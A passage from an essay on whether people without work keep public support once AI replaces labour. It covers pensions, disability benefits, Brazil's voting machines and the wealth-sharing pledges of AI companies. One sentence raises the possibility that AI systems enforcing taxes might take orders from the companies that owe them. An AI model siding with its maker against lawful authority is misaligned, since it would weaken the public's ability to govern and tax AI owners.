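Oil money therefore does not determine how rulers treat people they don't need. The Gulf's ruling families wanted loyal citizens, while Obiang ruled a small population and had a brutal police force. The comparison also suggests that the order of events matters a great deal. Norway's voters already controlled the state when the money arrived, so they did not have to ask an oil-rich elite for the vote.

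### Pensioners, disabled people and votes

Trammell and Ho think pessimists about basic income may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, including those who are destitute, disabled or, especially, old. Public pensions alone take about 8% of national output in the average rich country. If people who contribute nothing inevitably lost support, we would expect these payments to be much smaller.

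Old people are also unusually powerful voters. In the American presidential election of 2024, about 75% of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with about 48% of those under 25. Younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them one day and would otherwise have to look after their own parents. Many people also believe that pensioners earned their pensions by working, and Gauthier made an exception for the old on the same ground. A person who had never been able to find work could not use that argument.

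Disabled people are a harder test because they are fewer and tend to vote less often. Countries support them, but often on worse terms. In the United States, a single person can receive the main benefit for poor disabled people only with savings of $2,000 or less. Congress set that limit in 1989 and had still not raised it in 2025, despite inflation.

In Britain, both votes and conscience have led politicians to reverse or abandon benefit cuts. In 2024 the Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners, but it restored the payment to most of them in 2025, after the party did badly in local elections. That summer it planned to tighten the rules for a disability benefit, which would have cost hundreds of thousands of people money. The government dropped the change after more than 120 Labour members of parliament objected. Some of these members may have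 feared for their seats, but disabled people are a small minority in most constituencies, so many probably acted on principle.

The economist Thomas Fujiwara has better evidence of what votes do. In the 1990s Brazil replaced paper ballots with electronic machines that showed pictures of the candidates. Many people who could barely read had been spoiling their ballots by accident, and the machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. Some places got the machines before others, so Fujiwara could compare places with and without them. He found that state governments shifted spending towards health care, which poor people relied on, and that less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies.

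These mothers were just as poor and deserving before the machines arrived, so moral concern alone had not been enough to get them the extra care. But they had received some care before their votes counted. This suggests that votes affect how much support people get, but that people would still get some without the vote.

Prisoners are an extreme case. Nearly all American states bar people in prison for serious crimes from voting, and many voters have no sympathy for them. Prisons still have to give prisoners food and medical care, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Constitution. The care is often poor, as one would expect when judges require something few voters want to pay for. It also depends on officials obeying the courts.

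Nobody knows exactly how much of the support for non-workers depends on votes. If an AI elite ended elections, people would lose the protection that seems to matter most when budgets are tight, and would have to rely on the courts and the elite's conscience. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that elections will survive and that voters will tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats more readily than they tax entrepreneurs now. He suggests finding out whether AI companies instruct their systems to side with the company or the government when the two conflict, because taxes will have little effect if the machines that enforce them take orders from the people who owe them.

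### What AI companies have promised

Leaders of AI companies have often said that everyone will share in the wealth. Elon Musk has endorsed a universal basic income, as Trammell and Ho note, but endorsing a government payment does not commit him to anything. In February 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that everyone on Earth might receive a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use as they liked. He did not promise this, and the allowance would help a hungry person only if she could exchange it for food.

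Amodei has made more definite commitments. According to Alexander, he has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of theirs. These pledges are admirable and may well be sincere, but such pledges are usually not legally binding, and they let donors choose the causes. A founder could fulfill the 80% pledge by funding medical research or AI safety work and give nothing to people who had lost their jobs.

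OpenAI's legal structure once limited its early investors to earning 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, because the public would get nearly all the gains if AI came to earn most of the money in the world. He was alarmed when OpenAI announced plans to change this structure, and noticed that the nonprofit's new purpose was to fund charitable work in areas like health care, education and science.

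The company completed the change in October 2025. It removed the limit on profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation said it would begin by spending $25 billion on curing diseases and on protecting society from the risks of AI. The whole stake, divided equally among everyone in the world, would have given each person a single payment of about $16.

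The law constrained OpenAI to some extent. The company could not go ahead until it had satisfied the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. They obtained conditions, including that the foundation keep the power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation also owns its shares, which makes them more secure than a billionaire's pledge, because the investors cannot simply take them back. But the limit on profits lasted only about six years and ended while OpenAI still needed workers, customers and the goodwill of regulators.

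OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Alexander questions how far this status binds Anthropic. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own a substantial number of shares can sue directors for failing to strike that balance. An unemployed seamstress in Bangladesh could not sue an AI company for breaking its promise to benefit humanity.
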